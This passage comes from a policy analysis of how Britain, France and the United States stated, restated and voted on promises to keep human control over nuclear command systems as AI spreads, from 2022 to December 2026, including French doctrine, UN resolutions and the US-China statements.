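The doctrine also deliberately leaves vague the "vital interests" that would justify nuclear use. Burkhard told the committee that it avoids thresholds because an adversary could manoeuvre around them. An automatic launch system needs a threshold, such as nuclear explosions on French soil followed by a loss of contact with Paris. France could have a secret one, but its public case for deterrence relies on an elected president judging a situation that nobody has defined in advance, which is hard to reconcile with automatic launch on a preset condition.

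This is only an inference from the doctrine. Like the 2020 American handbook and the 2021 British review, the French rule specifies only who decides on nuclear use.

### The official texts on AI

Florence Parly, the minister for the armed forces, set out the French approach to military AI in a speech at Saclay, near Paris, on 5 April 2019. A ministry task force published a report that September. *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Fayet, 2023), a review of French official and academic writing for the European Leadership Network, discusses both. Parly called AI a priority for national defence and indispensable to keeping France's operational superiority. Fayet lists seven areas in which France wanted to develop it, including intelligence, cyber defence, logistics and health, but not nuclear deterrence.

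The task force wanted AI to support decisions in command centres at every level, including the strategic one, before, during and after an operation. Software would sort incoming data and suggest options in order of priority, while a human commander stayed in the loop at decision points. A president choosing among nuclear options could use very similar software. But Fayet found that the word "nuclear" does not clearly appear in these documents, and the task force excluded lethal systems from its scope.

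In a paper on command dated July 2022, the same month as the joint working paper, the armed forces' joint doctrine centre expected new tools to allow "the targeted automation of decision-making processes" by 2040. Fayet found no particular remarks on nuclear deterrence there either. Fayet's explanation, which fits Burkhard's account, is that nuclear strategy belongs to the president and the president's personal military staff, so a doctrine centre with no direct link to the nuclear staff cannot discuss it.

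France's firmest limit on military AI concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which it has said it will not develop. It rejects letting a machine decide whether people live or die if the machine operates "in a fully autonomous manner, beyond any human control". That would surely rule out a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself. But it would not rule out a launch system that an officer could stop, because that is not beyond any human control, or software that only advises a president, because the software does not take the decision. Item vii of the joint paper does cover such advice, because it includes the word "informing".

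The *Revue nationale stratégique* of November 2022, the government's general statement of defence strategy, is the only text in this group that clearly deals with nuclear weapons. Its first objective is a "robust and credible" nuclear deterrent, and Burkhard counted 31 uses of the word *dissuasion*. It also covers AI as a way to sort the mass of data from modern sensors. Judging by Fayet's evidence, it does not connect AI with nuclear weapons. The *Revue* came out within weeks of the American Nuclear Posture Review, and the French government could have used it to restate item vii in its own name, as Washington had just done.

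### Fayet's silence and Saltini's emphasis

Fayet concluded in November 2023 that no official French document directly addressed AI in NC3, or even the broader link between AI and nuclear strategy. This was partly because few people in France work on these questions, AI seemed too immature for serious treatment in research or doctrine, and the French debate on deterrence is conservative. Most officials in the field considered AI a non-subject and thought talking about it would reduce the "purity" of nuclear deterrence.

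The worry about purity fits French doctrine, which treats nuclear weapons as different in kind from all others, with no purpose except to prevent war. France has a communications system reserved for nuclear orders and stays out of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. An AI strategy that listed deterrence alongside drones and maintenance would presumably have made nuclear weapons look like an ordinary military system.

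Fayet criticizes the French debate for treating AI in NC3 as either too dangerous to discuss or too unthinkable to need discussion. Campaigners at Initiatives pour le désarmement nucléaire, a French disarmament group, had already complained that a think-tank report on military AI left out deterrence.

Of these explanations, immaturity is the least convincing. A government can promise not to let a machine make a decision long before any machine is fit to make it, as Britain and the United States did. The president's sole authority over doctrine probably explains more, at least for documents written by the defence ministry.

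Saltini, writing in the same month, instead read French official sources as emphasizing the central role of humans in nuclear decisions and giving an assurance that humans will always play a part. Saltini also noted that there was no official discussion of AI in the nuclear domain, so the two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. The accounts are not independent, because Saltini's study drew on Fayet's review, which the same project had commissioned.

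The documents support Fayet and Saltini on different points. French officials constantly stress the role of one human being, the president. They do so to explain why the decision is democratically legitimate and why no ally shares in it, so they are ruling out control by generals and foreign governments. Fayet is right that they had not applied this to AI. Saltini's stronger claim, that humans will always have a role, fits the joint paper better than anything France is known to have published alone by then, but the joint paper does not mention AI.

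French officials seem to have held the view Saltini describes. Fayet reports that they distinguish "strategic tasks" such as nuclear deterrence, which humans must carry out, from tasks that AI can help with. This may be part of what the three governments meant when they called item vii "consistent with long-standing policy". But officials can drop or reinterpret an argument they have made more easily than a published commitment, and outsiders cannot quote the argument back to them.

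Fayet's review includes a sentence that resembles the missing national statement but was probably written by one officer, Gen. Pierre Réal. It rejects an AI that would carry out a nuclear mission from beginning to end without human supervision, and adds that French doctrine could not accept one "whatever the directions taken in this field by other powers". Fayet attributes the conclusion to the Defence Ethics Committee, as quoted by Réal, who wrote about AI while studying at a military college. But Réal's article appeared in May 2019, and the committee did not start work until 2020.

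### Asked about AI in parliament

Officials had an opportunity to fill the gap in early 2023, when the National Assembly's defence committee held its first series of hearings on deterrence since 2014. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition, à huis clos, de M. Emmanuel Chiva, délégué général pour l’armement* (2023) records that Emmanuel Fernandes, a left-wing deputy, asked Chiva, the head of the defence procurement agency, about the possibility that hypersonic weapons would leave so little time to react that states would resort to AI.

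Chiva replied that France watched AI and quantum computing closely but expected no "cliff effect", meaning no advance that would suddenly defeat French technology and doctrine. He said rivals already processed early-warning data with such techniques, and that this did not call into question the foundations of French deterrence. His answer was reasonable on whether the French arsenal would still work, but he did not mention human control or address whether France would let a machine react in a president's place.

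The exchange fits Saltini's observation that France worries less about AI itself than about other nuclear states relying on it too much. Réal had described how France might hold back in a crisis, for fear of provoking an unstable system, if a rival boasted about the role of AI in its nuclear forces. The rival would then gain from the boast even if it was false.

Philippe Errera, the foreign ministry's political director, appeared before the committee on the same day as Chiva. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, à huis clos, de M. Philippe Errera* (2023), he said France's disarmament record was better than that of any other nuclear-weapon state. He cited France's decisions to give up its land-based missiles, dismantle its test site and its plants for making fissile material, and reduce its alert posture. He wanted the five nuclear-weapon states to keep discussing strategic risk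 reduction, but objected to treating all their doctrines and practices as equivalent. His examples did not include human control, though it would have been a natural example of a good practice. The committee's chairman, Gassilloud (2023), called France probably the most responsible nuclear state of all in his foreword to the collected hearings, *Rapport d’information portant recueil d’auditions de la commission sur la dissuasion nucléaire*. He cited the small size of its arsenal, its openness about doctrine and its support for treaties, but not human control.

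None of these sources contains a 2022 promise by France, on its own behalf, to keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The French ambassador did not make one when the disarmament debate opened at the Review Conference that August, and the only French commitment Fayet cites is the joint one. France made national statements in other UN meetings that year, and one of them could contain such a promise. It would still have been much less prominent than the British and American ones, which their governments put into major strategy documents.

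Fayet thought the joint paper was not enough and that the allies needed further declarations to clarify, at least among themselves, what using AI in the nuclear domain means. Fayet also wanted France to support an initiative by all five nuclear-weapon states that would include a statement on keeping humans in the loop and better means of crisis communication.

### Less pressure to automate

France probably gave up very little by making the promise in the joint paper, because it had less reason than the United States to automate. It had no early-warning system of its own, so a French president could hardly have built a policy on launching before incoming missiles landed. An ally could still have passed on a false alarm, but nothing in the French posture required an immediate response.

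France does not need to retaliate quickly, because the submarine on patrol should survive a surprise attack. The aircraft are more exposed because they operate mainly from three bases, but they can move to others. According to the French Ministry of Armed Forces, a nuclear raid remains reversible after take-off until the president gives the order to engage. This gives the president time to reconsider after the aircraft have left, which is not possible once a submarine has launched its missiles.

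French plans for limited nuclear use do not require the speed of software either. If an adversary misjudged France's vital interests and attacked them, France could carry out a single nuclear strike as a warning, to show that the conflict had changed in nature and to make the adversary stop. The strike is optional, and France says it would not repeat it. Its value is almost entirely in the political message, so saving a few minutes with software would add little. France also refuses to take part in a graduated nuclear exchange, so it has less need than the United States for tools that rapidly rewrite strike plans during a nuclear war.

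Fayet describes French doctrine as limited to this warning and a second strike, which is slightly misleading. Burkhard told the deputies that France accepts the possibility of using nuclear weapons first, and the warning strike could be that first use. This matters little for automation, because a president who uses nuclear weapons first does not have to decide before an incoming missile arrives.

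Rocha qualifies this argument by noting that France is a medium-sized country with limited room to absorb an attack and far fewer weapons than the United States or Russia. Concentrating the decision in one person is supposed to allow a fast response, but without early warning, a surprise attack on Paris could kill the president before anyone had asked for an order. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for a similar problem, and this is the most plausible reason France might be tempted to automate. France has instead invested in hardened command posts and duplicate communications. Fayet found that French researchers do not expect a fully automated device to replace human responsibility in launch orders, even though automation could make the command system more reliable.

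Machine learning is more likely to enter a French nuclear decision through intelligence. The 2019 task force expected AI to contribute most by processing data, especially in military intelligence, where it could compare sources and reveal an adversary's moves early. The president relies on such assessments to judge whether France's vital interests are under attack. An error in them could mislead the president as badly as a false missile warning, although there would usually be more time to catch it. "Informing" is therefore probably the word in item vii that restricts France most.

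Early warning may become a French concern too. Saltini suggests that states willing to use nuclear weapons first, including France, might want AI-enhanced warning to detect threats quickly. The defence ministry's 2026 brochure on deterrence does not mention AI, but its list of current initiatives includes JEWEL, a European early-warning project that the ministry presents as a defence against conventional ballistic missiles. However, sensors that track a missile in flight cannot reliably tell what warhead it carries, and a president would be unlikely to ignore their data in a nuclear crisis. France would then have to decide, as the United States already does, how much of the assessment to leave to software.

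## What became of the commitments between 2023 and 2026

Britain, France and the United States have all repeated their 2022 commitments, mostly in texts about AI, which neither the joint working paper nor the NPR had mentioned. None is known to have withdrawn its commitment. But in 2025 they all voted against a UN resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems, and the Trump administration has said much less on the subject than the Biden administration did.

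### A clause that came and went

In February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague, the US State Department issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It listed good practices that any government could endorse without taking on a legal duty. One repeated, almost word for word, the promise of human control and involvement in item vii of the 2022 joint working paper. The three governments had used that wording to describe their own practice, and the United States was now recommending it to all states.

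Nine months later, in November 2023, the United States published a revised declaration that omitted the clause on human control of nuclear weapons. Dozens of governments endorsed it, including Britain and France. The revised text does not explain the omission. Perhaps the clause seemed out of place because nearly all the governments Washington hoped to attract had no nuclear weapons. Some of them also reject the idea that using these weapons is a "sovereign" choice, so the clause might have deterred them from endorsing the declaration. Both explanations are guesses. American policy does not seem to have changed, since officials continued to state it elsewhere, but the United States gave up a chance to have dozens of states endorse human control in writing.

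On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the State Department, told reporters that the United States, Britain and France had each made a clear commitment to leave decisions on nuclear use to humans. He said the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, which the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had not asked for.

Dean spoke mainly about the decision itself, which item vii takes for granted. A rival can more easily match a promise about the decision alone, because that promise does not restrict its use of software for warning and advice.

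In September 2024, participants at a second summit on military AI, held in Seoul, adopted a "Blueprint for Action" that brought back the missing clause on maintaining human control and involvement in the use of nuclear weapons. Fortune (2024) reports that nearly 100 countries took part, including the United States, China and Ukraine, and that the Blueprint is not binding. China did not sign it.

The drafters in Seoul added that the clause was without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. This met part of the objection that many non-nuclear states had raised at the 2022 Review Conference. Non-nuclear governments were willing to sign a sentence about "sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, at least when the text also restated the goal of abolition, which weakens one of the guesses about 2023.

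### One step of the process: Biden and Xi in Lima

Two months after Seoul, China accepted a narrower commitment. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and the White House announced that they had affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary of the meeting included the same point, according to a Reuters report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

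The Lima wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under it, either country could let software judge whether an attack was real and draw up the options for a response, provided that a human then made the choice. Item vii would require human control over those earlier actions if they were critical, and the NPR also covers the decision to stop using nuclear weapons. Dean had asked China to match the three Western states' promise, and China agreed to human control over the decision itself, which their promise implied but did not state.

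The narrower wording is more clearly linked to AI, because the White House placed it next to a sentence on developing military AI prudently and responsibly.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called human control over the decision "a good place to start" (The Star, *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024). He said that the United States and China, as leaders in AI, wanted to show that they could manage its risks while competing. The agreement did not, he said, come from a fear that either country was about to hand its weapons to AI.

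A wider promise would have been harder to write because, as Su and colleagues point out, the two countries define NC3 differently. In China it mainly means the software and applications used in technical command systems, while the American definition also covers situational awareness, planning, decision-making and the direction of forces. A joint promise about "NC3" could therefore have meant much less in Beijing than in Washington. Biden and Xi avoided that problem by mentioning only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this left out the steps where automation is most likely.

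### The 2025 vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), in which member states demanded that humans keep "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until the weapons are eliminated. They urged nuclear-weapon states that had not yet done so to publish policies affirming this and putting it into practice. Those policies should state that command systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

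The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, called this unsurprising but said the resolution had still created an important platform for discussing the human role in these systems.

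The three Western governments had explained their vote on 31 October, when the draft was before the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, the French representative said the draft did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The representative then restated item vii almost exactly, calling it the three countries' "long-standing commitment". In 2022 they had called it consistent with long-standing policy, and they now presented it as their position on AI.

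Their complaint about benefits was partly accurate. The Assembly had mentioned possible benefits of AI only for disarmament, such as verifying that states had given up weapons. It did not mention the earlier warning or better-informed decisions that the British Ministry of Defence had hoped for in 2022.

Wanting a more balanced text is still a weak reason for voting no, since a government that agrees with the demand can abstain, as China did. The substance of the resolution probably mattered more. The Assembly demanded control and oversight of the command systems themselves, perhaps including their routine communications, whereas item vii covers only critical actions. The resolution also asked states to inform "relevant forums" about how they implemented their policies. This was voluntary, with an exception for national security, but Britain, for one, refuses to discuss nuclear command arrangements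 in any detail. The three governments gave neither point as a reason.

The United States, the United Kingdom and France did not break their 2022 promise by voting against the text, because they opposed other states' wording for human control while repeating their own. But they turned down an opportunity to include the promise in a text that most of the world supported, and in which the Assembly had cited their own language with approval.

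The Assembly's citation credits only France and Britain with the wording of item vii, and mentions the United States only for the Lima statement with China. But the French representative had restated the joint wording in the name of all three countries a month before the resolution passed, nine months into Donald Trump's second term. That restatement is the best evidence that the Trump administration had kept the joint commitment.

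In the same statement, the three governments objected to another draft resolution because it described extended deterrence, the use of nuclear weapons to deter attacks on allies, as "hastening nuclear decision-making". They said this "does not reflect reality" and gave no further argument about timing.

The American objections went beyond nuclear matters. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States also voted against a more general resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one in 2024. The only other votes against it came from Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, so Britain and France did not oppose it. The American delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". That concern gives the United States a reason to oppose almost any UN text on AI,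 including one whose central demand it already accepts.

### No help from the 2026 Review Conference

In their October statement, the three governments also said they aimed to make the 2026 NPT Review Conference a success. The conference ended on 22 May without a consensus document, the third in a row to do so. According to Perry World House (2026), a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles and still could not get agreement.

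The conference adopted nothing that could turn item vii into a commitment by all the parties, whatever the three governments said about human control in their speeches there. The promise has therefore made no progress within the NPT since 2022, when the president's draft left it out. It has gone further at the Seoul summit and in the General Assembly, which both dealt with AI directly.

Kimball wrote in Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the five nuclear-weapon states had failed to hold sustained discussions on how each would apply the human-in-the-loop principle. He called the principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions or on ways to hold one another to account. He proposed a formal, ideally binding commitment by the main nuclear-armed states, and technical talks on automated "firebreaks" to stop AI-enabled actions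 from leading to nuclear escalation. Arms control specialists had proposed a similar idea, which they called "tripwires", to the American AI commission in 2021.

### American law and the change of president

Unlike its two allies, the United States has written a form of the promise into law. In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and other members of Congress introduced an early bill to prohibit federal spending on any launch of a nuclear weapon by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but that Congress did not pass it.

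Congress passed a milder provision in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, the annual defence policy law, which Biden signed in December 2024. Under the act, it is US policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, including the functioning of the weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions".

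That last phrase is stricter than "involvement", and having a human "on the loop" would not satisfy it. But the principle covers only the execution of a decision, not the warnings and advice that inform the president, which the joint paper and the NPR both cover. The provision also states policy without banning any spending or setting a penalty. Its main advantage over the NPR is that it does not lapse when a new administration writes a new review, and only Congress can repeal it.

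The Biden administration had meanwhile turned the NPR's promise into an instruction. In October 2024 the White House issued rules on AI for national security agencies, which forbade them to use AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The wording is very close to the NPR's, but the rules bind agencies in a way that a general declaration does not. They also made explicit that the promise was about AI, which the NPR had not said.

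It is unclear how much force those rules still have. In January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order on AI from which they derived and ordered a review of the measures taken under it. The NPR is the previous administration's policy, and Trump's administration can ignore it without announcing anything. His administration does not seem to have published a new one. In a November 2026 survey of nuclear policy, Perry World House cites a speech as the source for the current American approach and cites no new posture review.

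In that August 2026 speech, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said the United States would concentrate on "rationally employable, limited options" for managing escalation in a conventional war between great powers. Colby was not talking about AI, but a president who wants a choice of small strikes in a fast-moving war needs planners to adapt options quickly, and decision-support software is especially attractive for that job.

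STRATCOM, the command that runs the US nuclear forces, already relies on AI. Its head said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it analyse and interpret "vast data streams", according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026), the text of a speech Kimball gave in Italy that July. The previous commander had said in October 2024 that such tools gave the United States a "decision advantage".

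Neither remark contradicts the NPR, which does not bar AI from NC3. The data being analysed could be maintenance records as easily as missile warnings. But STRATCOM assesses warnings and prepares the president's options, so some of this analysis may well inform a nuclear decision. The commander's remarks, as Kimball quotes them, do not show whether a person has to act before the software's conclusions are passed on.

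### What was said after the Trump–Xi talks

The Treasury secretary made the Trump administration's most prominent statement on the subject. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, two months after the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The administration prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "AI". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November.

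The next day Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with the technology. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as adding that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Bessent counted the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip and said competition between the two countries would not affect it.

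Bessent's account does not mention nuclear weapons, but the understanding he described would cover a nuclear strike, since that is a major military action. It would also cover a large conventional attack, which none of the 2022 commitments does. It is weaker in other ways. Bessent spoke of humans being "involved" but not of control. He also referred to "military decisions that SI makes", which, taken literally, means the software decides while a human takes part. He was speaking in a television interview and probably did not choose his words with that distinction in mind, which is a good reason not to treat them as a new American policy.

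Voice of America reported in November 2026 that the agreement Bessent described appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Trump said only that the two sides agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". The Chinese account went a little further, saying the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke noted in December in *The AI arms race has a new front*. That principle covers AI in general and does not specifically commit either government on nuclear launches. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

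The 2024 Lima statement therefore remains the better text, and nothing Bessent said cancels it. It is narrower in scope, but it explicitly mentions nuclear weapons, the White House published it, and the Chinese summary included similar language.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks that week, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). "Nuclear risks" could mean anything from arsenal limits to crisis hotlines, so the description does not show that Russia has made the promise Dean asked for in 2024.

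### Britain repeats the sentence

British ministers have stayed much closer to the original text. The Conservative government promised "human political control" in June 2022, and the Labour government that took office in July 2024 has kept that promise.

Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, asked what work was under way on putting AI into nuclear command systems, and whether the government had commissioned research to identify high-risk uses. Lord Coaker, a defence minister, repeated the 2022 sentence word for word in reply. He added that only the prime minister could authorise the use of British nuclear weapons and that research on the risks of AI in "sensitive applications" was under way. UK Defence Journal also reports that he declined to go further because the government does not discuss nuclear command and control in detail.

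James Cartlidge, a Conservative MP, asked more specifically whether AI had supported routine nuclear operations or informed policy decisions about the nuclear force. The minister Luke Pollard replied that routine operations met "the highest standards and controls", and repeated the promise. Langford reports that Pollard said more detail would harm the "capability, security and effectiveness" of the armed forces.

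Pollard changed one phrase in the 2022 strategy's promise of political control, from "regardless of any use" of AI in strategic systems to "regardless of any potential application". The word "potential" is not enough to conclude that the ministry was not yet using AI in those systems, because Pollard had just declined to say whether it was, and Coaker kept the original wording.

The two answers strengthen the commitment but do not clarify it. Ministers from a second party have now adopted it, which matters because it has no basis in law. But both members of Parliament asked about the steps before a launch decision, and both ministers answered with a sentence about who controls the weapons. Four years on, the government has still not publicly defined "control" or "strategic systems", citing secrecy. Secrecy is a fair reason to withhold a list of systems, but a less persuasive reason not to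 explain whether "control" includes checking the information on which a prime minister would act.

*The UK's nuclear deterrent: A National Endeavour*, the government's guide for parliamentarians and the public, states that only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons, but it does not repeat the promise or mention AI. The file name includes the date July 2026, but the closing note says the guide was published in July 2025, which is the safer date for its contents. The omission is not a withdrawal, since the guide describes itself as a summary and not a full statement of policy. It does suggest that officials still regard the prime minister's authority as the main point and the clause about AI as an answer to give if asked.

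The guide also reports that Britain is buying at least 12 F-35A aircraft for NATO's nuclear mission. British pilots will fly them, but in a crisis the aircraft could carry American nuclear weapons, which would stay under American control. Britain's 2022 promise covers "our nuclear weapons" and so would not apply to those bombs. The American commitments would apply, but a British pilot would carry out the president's decision.

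### France speaks for all three

France has still not made a prominent promise of its own to match the British and American ones. Its clearest restatement of the commitment is a speech at the United Nations on 31 October 2025, made in direct response to a resolution about AI. The French representative gave the speech on behalf of "the United Kingdom, the United States and my own country".

French presidents give one major speech on nuclear deterrence in each term. President Emmanuel Macron had an opportunity to add to France's 2022 statement when he gave his on 2 March 2026 at Île Longue, the base of the French missile submarines. *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen* (Fayet, 2026) identifies two main announcements in the speech. France would build more warheads, and it would practise "forward deterrence" (*dissuasion avancée*), in which European partners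 could join French nuclear exercises and host French nuclear-capable aircraft in some circumstances.

Macron also set a firm limit. France would not share the "ultimate decision" or the planning or execution of a strike, and would judge for itself when its vital interests were at stake. Fayet considers the limit a necessary precaution because French parties at both ends of the political spectrum had attacked the plan before the speech. The limit therefore excludes foreign governments from the decision, and it addresses the role of machines no more than earlier French statements of the president's authority did.

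Forward deterrence could still affect how France keeps its promise. Aircraft at bases in Poland or Germany would need secure links to Paris, and the French president would receive more intelligence from partners through the planned consultations. Both would add steps to informing and carrying out a French decision. Fayet does not expect the plan to require any delegation of command, and notes that the JEWEL early-warning project has barely begun. Pressure to automate French early warning remains low for now.

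Macron's speech weakened a different part of the 2022 joint paper. In item iii, the three states promised openness about nuclear policy, doctrine and budgets, but France has now decided to stop publishing the size of its arsenal. Fayet points out that France will keep explaining its doctrine through talks and visits, but thinks it has given up a kind of moral advantage over more secretive states.

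### Where each commitment stands in December 2026

Perry World House wrote in November 2026 that governments had found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but had "not yet made formal commitments" to renounce one. This is right only if a formal commitment means a treaty or another binding agreement, because the three governments have put their promise on record at the United Nations twice, and an American statute covers part of it. The commitments are political and stand until a government withdraws or contradicts them.

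| | Promise made in 2022 | Latest dated restatement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | "Human political control" (June) | Ministerial answer, 2025 | Stands |
| United Kingdom | Joint working paper (July) | 31 October 2025 | Stands |
| France | Joint working paper (July) | 31 October 2025 | Stands, without a prominent national version |
| United States | Joint working paper (July) | 31 October 2025 | Stands |
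| United States | NPR, human "in the loop" (October) | White House rules, October 2024 | Not known to be withdrawn or repeated since January 2025 |

The two American entries differ because the Trump administration has endorsed the joint wording but is not known to have endorsed the NPR's. The defence act of 2024 preserves a requirement close to the NPR's human "in the loop", but only for carrying out a president's order. Since Trump returned to office, no American official is known to have repeated the NPR's promise about decisions to end nuclear use, and neither the joint paper nor the act expressly covers those decisions.

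## Why in 2022, and why in these words

The three promises of 2022 resemble one another, but they bind different governments, cover different actions and respond to different worries.

| | British AI strategy, June | Joint working paper, July | Nuclear Posture Review, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Britain | Britain, France and the United States | The United States |
| What is promised | "Human political control" | "Human control and involvement" | A human "in the loop" |
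| Which actions | Control of the weapons "at all times" | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use | The same, for a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Is AI named? | Yes | No | No |
| Are others invited to join? | Yes, all other nuclear states | Not in this promise | No |
| Problem the passage addresses | AI upsetting strategic stability, for instance by speeding up escalation | Nuclear war through misreading, accident or escalation | Accidental or unauthorised use |

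### One radar track under each promise

Suppose a radar detects several objects heading for a country. A machine-learning program classifies them as a missile attack, and another program ranks three possible responses, with retaliation first. The leader sees the warning and the list, has a few minutes to decide, and picks retaliation. Crews check the order and fire.

The leader's choice is the only step that clearly matters under the British promise. A prime minister who is free to pick another response, or none, has political control of the weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence did not require anyone to check the classification or the ranking.

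The joint paper covers more of the example, because both programs perform actions critical to informing the decision. Someone must be able to check the track against other data and reject the classification, and someone must be able to change the list. But France, the United Kingdom and the United States did not say whether a person must approve each result or only be able to overrule it.

Taken literally, the Department of Defense's promise to keep a human in the loop means that a person must pass on the classification before it can become a warning, and the list before it can reach the president. The promise would apply again later in the war if the software reported that the enemy had stopped firing.

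If the officers were removed and both results went straight to the leader's screen, Britain would still have kept its June promise but would probably have broken the joint one. The United States would have broken the NPR's promise as well. It would be a poor defence for a government to say that the leader is the human involved, since a leader with a few minutes and no access to the raw data has no control over how the software produced the warning.

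In the final case, the officers are back, but they have thirty seconds and a single confidence score. This arguably breaks none of the three promises, because none requires the reviewer to understand the program's answer or to have other evidence to test it against. Su and colleagues cite the Chinese researcher Lu Chuanying, who worries that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would leave people doubting its conclusions in an emergency. The older American practice of looking for confirmation from two different kinds of sensor would help more here than any of the promises.

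### What the dates rule out

Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 cannot have caused anything that governments had settled earlier, and the idea of the promise was certainly older. Americans had argued about automated launch in 2019, and in 2021 the AI Commission had recommended that the next NPR rule it out. Proposals for joint declarations of restraint also predated the invasion. In October 2021, NTI (2021) drafted commitments for the nuclear-weapon states to make around the Review Conference, including a statement of their "unique and special responsibility" to ensure that nobody uses nuclear weapons again.

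The texts themselves are harder to date. The British defence secretary's foreword mentions the invasion, so the ministry was still working on the strategy after February, but the nuclear passage does not mention Russia and takes its pledges on risk reduction from the 2021 Integrated Review. The Pentagon sent the classified NPR to Congress in March, a few weeks after the invasion, and outsiders cannot tell whether an earlier draft already contained the sentence on human decision authority. The three governments' joint paper condemns the invasion in its first paragraph, so they finished it after the war began. It also calls their duty as custodians "especially relevant" in the changed circumstances, which suggests that the idea already existed and the war made it more urgent.

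The statements came in 2022 largely because three suitable documents came out within five months that year. Britain was following up its defence review and its national AI strategy, both from 2021. A new American administration usually writes its own nuclear review. The pandemic had delayed the NPT conference by more than two years. If the conference had met on time, in April 2020, it would have met under a different American president and before the AI Commission had reported. But the governments still had to decide to include this promise in the documents.

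### Setting themselves apart from Russia

No official seems to have explained publicly why the three governments wrote the sentence on human control. The best account of the joint paper as a whole comes from Adam Scheinman, the American special representative for nuclear non-proliferation, who spoke at an online event in September 2022. According to the transcript, Chatham House's *Nuclear Proliferation in a Fragmenting World* (2022), he argued that Russia and China were modernising their nuclear weapons to support attempts to change the balance of power in their regions, while the three Western states were mostly replacing what they had, to preserve the status quo. He said the joint paper "was intended to point out these important distinctions", and he objected to people who painted all five states "with the same broad brush".

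Scheinman spoke a few weeks after Russia had blocked the conference's final document, which gave him a fresh reason to stress the contrast. But Secretary of State Antony Blinken had already drawn it on the opening day. He said the United States had called off scheduled missile tests and had not raised its nuclear alert level in response to Russian "saber-rattling" (U.S. State Department, 2022). President Putin had ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a "special regime of duty" on 27 February, according to the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace, although a senior American defence official could not confirm any specific moves. Blinken then presented the joint paper as a set of practices that "should be expected of every responsible NPT nuclear weapon state".

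Experts close to the three governments described them in similar terms. The Washington think tank CSIS runs talks among American, British and French specialists, which serving senior officials also attend. Writing in their personal capacities, the specialists issued a statement in 2022 that called the three countries "responsible stewards of the nuclear order" (CSIS 2022).

Scheinman and Blinken were in a position to know, so their account of the joint paper deserves more weight than an outsider's theory, but it does not explain item vii very well. Scheinman's distinctions concerned strategy and modernisation, and neither has much to do with machines. Stressing human control is also an odd way to make Russia look bad, because the nuclear threats of 2022 came from a human leader in full control of his weapons. Saltini found that all five nuclear-weapon states stress human oversight of nuclear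 decisions, although they may not mean the same thing by it.

The contrast is fainter still in the national documents. The Department of Defense condemned Russia's threats at length in the opening pages of the NPR and promised to "act as a responsible nuclear power". On the page with the promise to keep a human in the loop, the department mentions Russia only as a country with which the United States has long experience of dialogue and crisis management.

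The invasion helps explain why three governments signed the joint paper and not five. In a June speech, the U.S. State Department's *Keynote Remarks at the 2022 UK PONI Annual Conference* (2022), Bonnie Jenkins, the American under secretary of state for arms control, discussed the five-power talks, which the United States had just begun to chair. The United States had meant to carry on the group's work on risk reduction, but after the invasion it was "continuing to assess how to move forward". The joint paper followed a month later. Most likely the three governments went ahead alone because they no longer expected to make progress with Russia. In that case the war explains who signed the paper and its tone, but they could have written item vii in the same words without it.

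### An offer to states without nuclear weapons

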